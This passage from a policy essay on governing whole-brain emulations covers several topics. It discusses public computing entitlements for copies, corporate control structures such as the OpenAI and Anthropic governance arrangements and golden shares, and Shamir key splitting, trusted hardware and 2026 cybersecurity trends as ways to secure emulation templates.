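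Officials now have wide discretion over who receives public computing. Access to Isambard-AI depends on merit, with priority for projects of clear scientific, economic or social value, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Companies that the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund selects can receive up to a million chip-hours, according to the University's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. These are sensible ways to choose research projects and start-ups, but an emulated dissident who had to show value to the nation every six months would soon lose the computing they need to keep running.

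Chomanski doubts that even well-intentioned public agencies would protect emulations well. Several studies of child protection found that official investigations made no difference to children's wellbeing, and most voters would know too little about emulations to notice a failure. Chomanski would rather let emulations hire competing protection agencies and choose their citizenship, so that companies would want their business and states would want their taxes.

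This would work for emulations with money. But if wages are only slightly above running costs, as Hanson expects, even an emulation with a job could pay little for taxes and protection. One that cannot find work has nothing to offer either a company or a state. Competition could protect the most productive emulations, but the others would need public support from a provider that cannot use it against them. That would require several safeguards:

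- Allocation by rule. A statute should fix who qualifies and for how much, without any test of merit. Payment should continue automatically if the legislature fails to pass a budget.
- Courts that can order continued running. Judges are slow by an emulation's clock, so it should keep running until the judge decides. A host could pause it first only in an emergency, with a hearing within days. A different operator should hold a recent saved state, so that it can carry out the order if the ministry refuses.
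- Several operators in several jurisdictions, each with its own money. EuroHPC's machines are spread across Europe, but EuroHPC pays half the running costs of the largest ones, so a single budget dispute could affect them all.
- A right to move between operators without giving a reason.

### What moving would take

Moving an emulation means copying it, starting the copy elsewhere and erasing the original. If the old host keeps the original, it can start the person again, and the new copy may never find out. For a similar case, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded. An emulation's right to move should include such a ban, and somebody other than the old host would have to check the erasure.

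Slovenia's Vega supercomputer has links to other centres that carry 600 gigabits a second, enough to transfer a two-petabyte emulation in about seven and a half hours. A thief could use the same links. A custodian's daily cap on outgoing data would stop the thief, but it would also make a legitimate transfer too slow to be practical. Sending encrypted drives by lorry would be safer, with the custodian and both hosts checking them at each end.

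The right to move also requires spare capacity, since emulated people cannot use it if every public machine is full. Keeping room for one emulation free costs $350 million a year at present prices, which ten countries could split at $35 million each. If a host with a hundred emulations closed, most of them would still have to wait in storage, so the law should set a maximum wait and require the order to be decided by lot.

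### An entitlement for each copy

Giving every copy its own entitlement would reward the people who copied themselves most. Suppose a public budget pays to run 1,000 copies full-time, and 1,000 people have one copy each. One of them then makes 9,000 more. If all 10,000 copies share the running time equally, that person's copies get 90 per cent of it, and everyone else runs a tenth as much as before. If the budget instead grows to run every copy full-time, the extra copies cost taxpayers $180 million a year, even at $20,000 each. Human welfare systems also support extra children, but people can't have children nearly as fast as emulated people could copy themselves.

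Tradeable allowances would make this worse. Members of one of Shulman's superorganisms could each claim an allowance, agree to be paused and give their hours to the group. An employer could do much the same with docile copies. So only the copy that receives hours from a public allowance should be able to use them, at least until regulators can detect this kind of pooling. This restriction would remove most of the advantage of making allowances tradeable.

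An alternative is to give each scanned person a single entitlement that all their copies share. Nobody would then gain public running time by copying, but copies would lose time because of decisions they did not make. If a host made 99 unauthorised copies of a woman who already had one, the first copy would lose 99 per cent of her public running time.

Another option is to make whoever starts a copy pay for its upkeep in advance, as parents have to support their children. If running a copy cost $20,000 a year, an endowment earning 4 per cent would have to be $500,000. At today's running costs it would have to be $8.75 billion, which would rule out almost all copying.

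The best arrangement would probably give each scanned person one full entitlement, held by a named copy, and give every other copy a right to storage and a week of running time each year. Whoever started one of these other copies would have to pay for anything more. If the starter went bankrupt or had broken the law, a levy on all hosts would cover the copy's minimum.

Unlawfully started copies are the hardest case, because refusing to support them would punish them for someone else's crime. But if six officials secretly made forty copies of one of their group and were caught, the copies would still have a claim on public computers for as long as they lived. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. The right to run should therefore not come with a vote or a government post. Hosts should also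 not control the count of copies that determines their payments, since they could then claim money for people who do not exist.

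## Trusts, nonprofit control and golden shares in the developing company

Until somebody builds an emulation, custodians and public hosts will have little to do, and the developing company will set its own rules through its charter and investor agreements. Whoever controls the company when it succeeds will own the first plant and the first templates. Several companies have tried to bind themselves to a purpose that neither investors nor managers can drop. One is a small start-up, and the others make AI, medicines, beer or ice cream.

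### Eon Systems and Carboncopies

The start-up is Eon Systems, which built the virtual fly. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning that it has ordinary shareholders and its charter names a public purpose alongside profit. One of its investors, Untapped Ventures, reports that Eon raised $3.5 million in a seed round led by Protocol Labs and aims to emulate a complete mouse brain within two years. Untapped's reasons for investing include new approaches to neurological disease and faster AI development.

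Eon Systems says its mission is to emulate "human-scale intelligence", and it has promised to publish a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is and to invite comments on it. Neither its mission page nor its account of the fly covers who would own a human scan, who could start a copy or what would happen to the templates if somebody bought the company. These gaps do no harm while Eon works on flies and mice. Its advisers include Hanson and Sandberg, who have written at length about such problems, but advisers have no vote on a company's board.

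Incorporating as a public benefit corporation does little to fill the gaps. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, the directors of such a corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and the purpose in the charter. But only shareholders can elect the directors or sue over the balance, and to sue they need 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Since 2020 the board and holders of a simple majority of the shares have been able to remove the purpose.

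Suppose investors hold 60 per cent of such a company, and a security contractor offers a high price for its templates. The investors can elect directors who favour the sale and vote to drop the company's purpose if it blocks the sale. The people whose brains the templates copy could perhaps sue over their consent forms, but not to enforce the purpose.

Carboncopies is a charity, so it has no shareholders and nobody can buy it. It is based in California, where the attorney general can sue a charity's directors for misusing its assets. The foundation is drafting an ethics framework that covers informed consent and fair access, according to Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025). It also wants emulation to arrive as soon as possible, which gives it a reason to pass its results to whichever company can use them first. A charity funded by donations could not pay for a $100 billion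 wiring map, so it would probably have to work with a company or start one.

### Who appoints, who sues and who amends

Four other forms give power to someone besides the ordinary shareholders. A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a company and appoints its directors. A purpose trust holds special shares that elect directors, and its trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. An industrial foundation, common in Denmark, is a self-governing body that holds a controlling stake in a business. A golden share, usually held by a government, carries a veto over specified decisions regardless of its economic value.

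| Form | Who appoints the company's board | Who can sue | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders above a minimum holding | The board and a majority of shares |
| Nonprofit parent | The charity's directors, who usually choose their own successors | The state attorney general, against the charity's directors | The charity's directors, within limits the attorney general enforces |
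| Purpose trust with special shares | Trustees, for some or all seats | Whoever the trust agreement or the law names as enforcer | Whoever the trust agreement names |
| Danish industrial foundation | The foundation's board, by voting its shares | The foundation authority can act against the foundation's board | The foundation's board, with the authority's approval |
| Golden share | Ordinary shareholders, though the holder may name a director | The holder, against decisions taken without its consent | Shareholders, but the holder must agree to lose its veto |

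None of these forms ordinarily lets a scanned person or a copy vote or sue to enforce the purpose. The purpose trust would be the easiest to adapt, because its founders can name an enforcer in the trust agreement. An emulation company could give that role to a scan custodian or an outside protector of copies.

### How OpenAI's board lost to its staff

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015. When it needed more money than donors would give, it set up a profit-making subsidiary under the charity's board. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft and the other investors had no vote. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed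 him left the board.

OpenAI's directors had trouble enforcing their dismissal of Sam Altman because Microsoft ran the company's computers, held a licence to its technology and had offered jobs to its staff, so the work could have continued without the charity. No court overruled the directors, and nobody amended the charter. Gioino describes a paper by Idan Reiter and Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School. Fried argues that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, the directors most concerned about safety left, and leading safety researchers later left too.

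At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the charity would have given up control. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On 28 October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions:

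- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. Its chair may observe the company's board but not sit on it.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not be directors of the company.
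- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

An emulation company could adopt the third condition by giving a committee the power to stop new copies from starting, but not to stop those already running.

Fried doubts that the new arrangement constrains anyone more than the old one did. Nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, and he says Altman chose the current board. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the terms to help it sell shares to the public. Private enforcement has done little so far. In May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who had sued OpenAI. The main outside enforcers are therefore the two state attorneys general, elected officials who have many other duties and no permanent presence in the company.

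### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, another AI developer, planned its structure before it had much to lose. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the purpose trust they helped to design. The company chose the first five trustees, who have no financial stake in it. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust.

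The designers provided three ways to amend the trust:

1. The trustees and the shareholders agree.
2. The trustees and the directors agree, but only until the trust gains the power to elect most of the board.
3. A large enough supermajority of shareholders votes for the change, whether or not the trustees agree.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls the third route a "failsafe" and explains that the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Fried considers the failsafe the best feature of the design, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will not go too far. It also weakens the protection against capture, since anyone who assembled enough votes could lawfully remove the trustees.

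Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Before the sale, it published its rules in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
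| T (one share) | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can fill those seats without anyone else's support. One of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). According to the filing, the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company while they stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

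Both the founders' share and the employees' votes would need changing for emulation. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained for 90 days. That limit depends on people retiring and dying, and emulated founders might do neither. Employee votes are a sensible check on a company that has to persuade people to work for it, but not on one that can copy them. An emulation company should set a fixed end date for its founders' powers and, as in a custodian's elections, allow one staff vote per scanned person.

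Vacant seats can also remove a majority that exists on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 the trust had three directors on the board and one seat vacant since a resignation in May. The other three directors were two founders and an investors' representative, and the founder who was chief executive could break most ties. The trust's directors therefore could not outvote the others for more than four months. A charter could prevent this by letting the remaining guardian directors cast the missing vote.

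Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, still served in late 2026. The founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, had left, and the newer members included a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Four trustees held office and one seat was empty. Trustees fill vacancies by majority vote, so three people could decide who joined them. If the trustees choose directors the same way, those three could also pick most of the board.

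The trust's right to advance notice would suit an emulation company well. Anthropic must notify the trustees before certain actions, which loops says include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. An emulation company could likewise be required to notify its trustees before a template or the neuron model left its site. But Anthropic may withhold information from the trustees to protect customers' confidentiality, and in an emulation company that exception could hide who was renting copies and for what.

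Suppliers can have influence even without votes. Amazon owns about 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google about 13.4 per cent, both without general voting rights. Zinner reports that suppliers' contracts also govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, though there is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to apply pressure. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. An emulation company would have similar bills, and the people it emulated would depend on its computers to stay alive.

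### What Danish foundations show about durability

AI companies have used these structures for only a few years, but Denmark's industrial foundations are much older. They control about a quarter of the country's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A founder who gives shares to such a foundation cannot take them back, and the board needs official approval to change the foundation's charter.

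The economist Steen Thomsen has studied foundation-owned companies for three decades. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), he compared types of owner among the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that foundation-owned companies performed no worse than others. In 2004, Thomsen and Caspar Rose reached a similar conclusion about listed companies. These findings matter because economists would expect a company to do badly if nobody who controls it gains from its profits.

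*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen et al., 2018) uses Danish company data to compare foundation ownership with other kinds. The foundations kept their stakes for longer, and their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. A widely quoted summary of this research puts the chance of surviving 40 years at about 60 per cent for foundation-owned companies and 10 per cent for others. Some of that gap is probably due to selection, since founders tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded. Survival also doesn't show that a company has kept its purpose, because a small group can run it for a century for their own ends.

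Research by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen bears more directly on capture. They found that companies performed better when there was more "managerial distance" between them and their foundations, meaning that the two had different people on their boards and worked in different places. They measured financial results, but separate boards should also make it easier for a foundation to question its company. That supports Fried's complaint about OpenAI's overlapping boards.

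The Novo Nordisk Foundation showed in 2025 how quickly a controlling foundation can change a company's board. It holds about 28 per cent of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77 per cent of the votes. In October the company's chair and six other independent directors announced they would leave after a disagreement with the foundation over how much of the board to replace. The following month the foundation's own chair became chair of the company. The foundation wanted a faster recovery after a fall in sales growth, and it may have been right. But anyone who had gained control of the foundation's board could have done the same, and other shareholders would not have had enough votes to resist.

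### Golden shares in steel and oil

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government took a golden share as a condition of approving the deal. The company needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, transfer production or jobs abroad, cut its promised investment or close certain plants early. The government can also appoint a director. President Trump holds these powers while in office, after which they pass to the Treasury and Commerce Departments.

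The government used its influence within three months. U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, though it said it would keep paying the workers. The company reversed its decision after the commerce secretary warned that the president would use the golden share. The veto worked as intended, but it also gave one politician a say in how a factory was run. With a golden share in an emulation company, the same officeholder could demand copies for a ministry in return for consent to a new data centre.

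European governments kept many golden shares when they privatised state companies in the 1980s and 1990s. In June 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled on three sets of them. It held that France's share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine unlawfully restricted the movement of capital, because investors could not tell when the minister would refuse permission to buy a large stake. It also ruled against Portugal, but it upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies because the minister could object only to specified decisions, had 21 days to do so, and had to give reasons that a court could review. In 2003 the court ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA.

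The court was protecting investors, but the Belgian limits would also protect emulated people from the state. A minister would find it hard to use the veto as a bargaining tool if it applied only to a short list of decisions, had to be used by a deadline and could be reviewed by a judge. An emulation charter could limit the golden share to the sale of the plant, the transfer of templates and any change to the copying rules, and exclude decisions about which copies run.

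### What a veto cannot hold

Selling a company requires signatures and entries in a share register, and a court can block or undo a sale that violates a veto. But much of what makes an emulation company powerful can leave the company without this paperwork.

Staff can resign, and few people can do this work. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If 50 specialists followed a dismissed chief executive to a new company, the board would keep the microscopes but might have nobody who could use them. A board that already had emulated specialists could copy those willing to stay, but it would then depend on copies who might be loyal to the dismissed chief executive.

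Investors can withhold the next payment. Schons's cost estimate for the first human wiring map is about 29,000 times what Eon raised in its seed round. Whoever provides that money will probably ask for changes to the charter, and a company that cannot pay its bills will find it hard to refuse. OpenAI's structure developed this way. Fried says nobody chose it as the best arrangement, because each need for funds narrowed the options. The holder of a golden share can veto an investor's terms, but the company may still find nobody willing to invest on better ones.

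A thief can carry a template out on a hundred drives, and a court order against the company does not erase that copy. The company can also lose control of a template by licensing it. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel, but the next year Unilever gave that company permanent rights. An emulation company's charter should therefore apply its veto to licences as well as sales, and ban permanent licences.

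Defenders of these structures can reply that they were never meant to be unbreakable. A veto forces a captor to act slowly and in public, which gives staff, courts and legislators time to respond. OpenAI's restructuring supports this argument, because the company needed two attorneys general to accept the change, and after months of public argument the charity still appointed the board. Anthropic's rules also became much easier to examine once it had to file them with a regulator. The company now publishes a yearly account of its progress, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) includes commentary from the trust.

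The reply is convincing for mergers, charter amendments and anything else that a company has to announce. It is much weaker for a faction, since six officials who start forty copies over a weekend don't have to announce anything. Delay is also less useful once copies are running, because the copies can prepare faster than humans can argue. And a government that can restrict a developer through export controls does not need to persuade its trustees.

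These forms are therefore most useful early, before the company owns a template. Eon could create a trust now at little cost, but a company about to spend $100 billion would have to negotiate one with its backers. The trust would be stronger if its trustees also held something the company needs to start a copy, such as part of the key that unlocks a template.

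## Whether splitting keys can secure scans and computers

If the trustees of an emulation company hold part of the key to its templates, a chief executive who has won over the staff and investors still cannot start a copy without the trustees. The general method is threshold key control, in which a custodian encrypts a template and splits the key among n holders so that any k of them, but no fewer, can use the key.

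The mathematics of splitting keys is old and sound, but the method may still fail to protect scans and computers. The key holders may all answer to one employer or government, and a computer must decrypt a template to run it.

### How Shamir's scheme splits a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer then at MIT, proposed using a curve to divide the secret instead.

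Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. In general, k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. Whoever splits the key makes the secret, D, the constant term of such a polynomial and picks the other coefficients at random:

q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Holder 1 receives the value q(1), holder 2 receives q(2), and so on. Any k holders can work out the polynomial from their values and calculate q(0), which is the secret, D. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, so that fewer than k values reveal nothing about the secret's size.

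Suppose any three of five holders should be able to recover the secret, the secret is 11, and the prime is 23. A threshold of three requires a polynomial of degree 2. With random coefficients 3 and 2, the polynomial is q(x) = 11 + 3x + 2x². At x = 4 it equals 55, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23.

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value received | 16 | 2 | 15 | 9 | 7 |

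Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover D with the formula D = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). This gives 48 − 6 + 15 = 57, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 23. Holders 2, 3 and 4 use D = 6q(2) − 8q(3) + 3q(4), which gives −81. Adding 92, a multiple of 23, again gives 11.

If holders 1 and 2 try to recover the secret without a third holder, they know only that it is 42 + q(3). The missing value could be anything from 0 to 22, and each possibility gives a different secret, so they have learned nothing about the secret, and a faster computer would not help. A real key can have 78 digits, but the procedure is the same.

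Shamir also shows how to replace the holders' values without changing the key. The custodian draws a new random polynomial with the same constant term and gives each holder a new value. A thief who stole one value last year and two this year cannot combine them, because they come from different polynomials.

### The odds of capture and deadlock

Suppose five holders act independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a separate 10 per cent chance of refusing to take part. The table shows how k affects both dangers.

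| Holders needed | Chance that enough are corrupt | Refusals that block all use | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

If using the key takes three of five holders, the chance of capture is about 0.9 per cent, less than a tenth of the chance that a given holder is corrupt. But any three holders can also block the others by refusing to take part. Adding holders reduces both dangers. The six-of-nine split that Forethought proposes for a finished AI model would have a one in 16,000 chance of capture and a 0.8 per cent chance of deadlock.

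Deadlock does little harm while a template is in storage. It is more serious for people who are running, because a host that loses power needs the key to restart them from encrypted saved states. Three holders could keep them paused indefinitely by not answering. The custodian could issue a separate key for restarts that needs only two holders, but two corrupt holders could then use a saved state to start an extra copy.

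All these figures depend on the holders being independent. If three of the five work for one government, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it orders them to cooperate, the chance of capture rises from 0.9 to 5.8 per cent. If only two work for that government, it still needs one of the other three, and the chance is about 2.2 per cent.

An employer or supplier can link holders in the same way. If five institutions in five countries keep their values in the same model of secure device, one flaw in it would expose all five. Copies of one person should count as a single holder, since whatever persuades one will probably persuade the rest. A sensible rule for a three-of-five key is that no government, employer, supplier or clan may have power over more than two holders.

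### Root key ceremonies

The internet already relies on a key that several people guard together. The domain name system translates names into network addresses, and a chain of digital signatures lets computers check that the answers are genuine. The root key sits at the top of that chain. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps it at two sites, in Virginia and California.

APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) describes the precautions. The key is inside tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect interference. ICANN switches them on only for a formal ceremony, normally four times a year, with outside witnesses. Each site has seven outside officers, and at least three must attend. Another seven people hold shares for recovering the backup, and five of them are needed to do it.

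In *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*, Kolkman (2017) writes that his duties as an officer in Virginia included helping to open the safe deposit box that holds the smart cards for operating the devices. He calls the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful".

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 officers and share holders from 17 countries, and only three of the 21 people are American. Anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI, or Verisign, which publishes the signed records, is barred from serving. This is close to the independence a template key would need. But both sites and all the smart cards are in the United States, so the holders' nationalities would offer little protection if the American government seized the buildings.

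ICANN also made an exception to its rules in April 2020, when the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. Several of them mailed the keys to their boxes to ICANN's staff and watched the ceremony by video. ICANN did this openly and nobody suspects it of misusing the keys, but for that ceremony one organisation's staff physically held keys that the design had divided among outsiders. A template's custodian would need spare key holders near each site to avoid making the same exception in an emergency.

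### Two-person rules for nuclear weapons

The American military applies a similar idea to nuclear missiles. Two officers staff each Minuteman launch control centre, and both must turn their keys at nearly the same time, on switches too far apart for one person to operate. A launch normally requires commands from two of a squadron's five centres, so four officers have to act. The other centres can cancel a command that only one centre has sent.

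These rules stop a rogue officer, but they do not limit the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. A ministry that split its template keys among its own officials would get the same result. The split might have stopped the six officials who copied one of their group over a weekend, provided they did not hold enough of the key between them, but it would not stop a minister to whom every key holder reports.

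Splitting a key among several holders also helps only if they check what they approve. In August 2007, crews at an air force base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber by mistake. Several people had a duty to check the missiles before take-off, but the error went unnoticed for about 36 hours. Key holders who approve a routine request for copies every week could become just as careless.

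### Why a running emulation is harder to protect

The root key can stay inside its device, which uses it to sign records. A template key decrypts the template, and a host needs the decrypted template to run a person. In Shamir's own example, a company's cheque-signing machine assembles the key briefly and then destroys it. Later methods let holders decrypt a file together without ever assembling the key. With either method, the decrypted template stays in the memory of the host's computers for as long as the person runs.

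A host that can read this memory can save a copy that needs no key. Holders who approved 20 copies for two years would have no control over what the host did with the saved copy. The scanning plant could also save an unencrypted copy, because it handles the template before anyone encrypts it.

Dividing a running emulation among hosts in different countries would prevent any one host from seeing all of it, but signals between distant sites are too slow for it to run at human speed. Hosts 1,000 kilometres apart could run it at no more than a fiftieth of that speed.

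### Trusted hardware

A more practical approach is to stop the host from reading what is on its own computers. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors that can run a program in an area closed to the machine's owner. The processor also signs a statement of which program it is running, with a key that the manufacturer built in. This step is called attestation.

The key holders could agree on a program that runs the licensed number of copies and never writes out an unencrypted state, and release their parts of the key only to processors that prove they are running it. The host would supply the building and electricity without seeing the template.

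In 2024 tests of language models on H100 chips, the sealed mode slowed typical requests by less than 7 per cent. A 7 per cent slowdown would add about $25 million to the $350 million an emulation costs each year. But the tests did not involve anything like 20,000 chips exchanging results thousands of times a second, and encrypting that traffic could slow an emulation much more.

Physical access is the main weakness. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to the machines defeated the protections on Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The manufacturers replied that they do not design these products to withstand physical attacks. That may satisfy a bank that rents computers from a reputable cloud company, but it is much less reassuring when the host is the party most likely to attempt capture, because the host's staff can open the racks.

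The holders would therefore need their own guards and cameras in the host's building. They would also depend on the chip manufacturer. If all 20,000 chips came from Nvidia, anyone who obtained its signing keys, by theft or by government order, could forge statements that convinced all five holders at once, even though they are in five different countries.

### Computation on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware with the template. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If a customer encrypts 4 and 5 and a host adds the encrypted values, the customer can decrypt the result and get 9, while the host learns none of the three numbers. A host could run an emulation this way without ever being able to read it.

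Few people have considered this for emulation. Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021) does so with the aim of preventing anyone from torturing emulated people. The post, by a self-described beginner, quotes a commenter who had built an encrypted neural network for the US Defense Department. According to the commenter, the method either restricts which operations a program can use or takes far too long, and the rules by which artificial neurons switch on and off are among the hard cases. Model neurons in a brain emulation would have similar rules.

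The slowdown still ranges from about a thousand to a million times, depending on the calculation, although engineers are developing specialised chips to reduce it. At a slowdown of 10,000 times, an emulation that would otherwise run at five times human speed would take about five and a half years to live through one day. That day would cost $1.9 billion at present prices, not counting the extra memory that encrypted data requires.

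Encryption would also not prevent the host from stopping the program or running the same encrypted state twice, though it would keep the host from reading the person's thoughts. A thief could do the same with a stolen file, but could not understand anything the person said or did without the key. Stolen workers would therefore be useless to an employer, but someone could still be running them. For the next few decades, guarded hardware is probably the only affordable protection for a running emulation.

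### Whether attackers or defenders are gaining

Since there are no templates to steal yet, the evidence on security comes from ordinary computers. AI changed that contest considerably in 2026.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agents search faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run, but that none of the weaknesses they use is new. The NCSC thinks good standard practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents are easy to detect at present, though later versions may be stealthier.

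David Chismon, who co-wrote the statement, had already predicted that attackers would gain more than defenders in the short term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives his reasons. An attacker's software can detect immediately whether a break-in has worked, so it can keep trying without supervision. A defender rarely gets such a clear signal and works on live systems, where a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack, so a person has to approve each step. Emulation hosts would have to be even more careful, because a bad repair could halt the emulated people running on the machine.

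Counts of software flaws support a similar conclusion. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November, while another count for the whole of 2025 came to 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers have used has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, so the number used has grown with the total. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

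Google's researchers use a narrower count but see the same trend. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they found 141 flaws that were both published and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attribute the rise mainly to attackers exploiting serious public flaws faster, rather than to a large increase in previously unknown ones.

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives software makers an AI model to search their code, and Anthropic reports some of the flaws it finds to open-source projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, only 217 of them labeled "fixed". Nearly 12,000 of the findings and 15 of the fixes had been added since September.

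That comparison exaggerates the gap. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the record covers only open-source software, so it omits what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. Some findings are also duplicates or mistakes. Still, volunteers who maintain open-source software cannot check thousands of reports as fast as a model can write them, and emulation hosts would probably run on a lot of that software.

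Some evidence also favours defenders. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that in July a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was helping people to find flaws more than to exploit them. Britain's AI Security Institute argues in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* that defenders can keep an advantage if they use AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and automate their response. But the July assessment came before the autumn rise in attacks, and in December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which calls for every organisation to reconsider its risks.

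Attackers therefore seem to be having more success against ordinary organisations, though careful ones can still keep most attackers out. A vault of stored templates could be among the best protected, since it can stay offline and open only for ceremonies. But a host has to exchange data with the outside world all day, and its templates would attract foreign intelligence services as well as the criminals responsible for most of the attacks in these figures.

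### What this means for openness

Eckersley and Sandberg think openness makes emulation safer only if owners can keep their computers secure. The evidence from 2026 does not support assuming that they can. But most of the successful attacks exploited lapses that good practice would have prevented, so the evidence does not show that insecurity is unavoidable.

At first, an emulation's size makes it hard to run secretly on someone else's hardware, because a data centre's owner would soon notice 20,000 chips doing unauthorised work. If computing became 10,000 times cheaper, thousands of ordinary companies would own enough hardware to run an emulation, including many that neglect basic security. Publishing the methods is therefore least dangerous in the early years, but nobody can withdraw them when the danger grows.

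One compromise is to publish methods for scanning and for securing computers, but hold back the working neuron model until hosts have shown that they can protect it. Someone who stole a template would then still lack the model needed to run it. However, the model's owner would keep an advantage over competitors. Requiring the owner to license the model to every host that meets the security standard would reduce that advantage, but each additional licensee is another place it could leak from.

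### A leaked scan cannot be replaced

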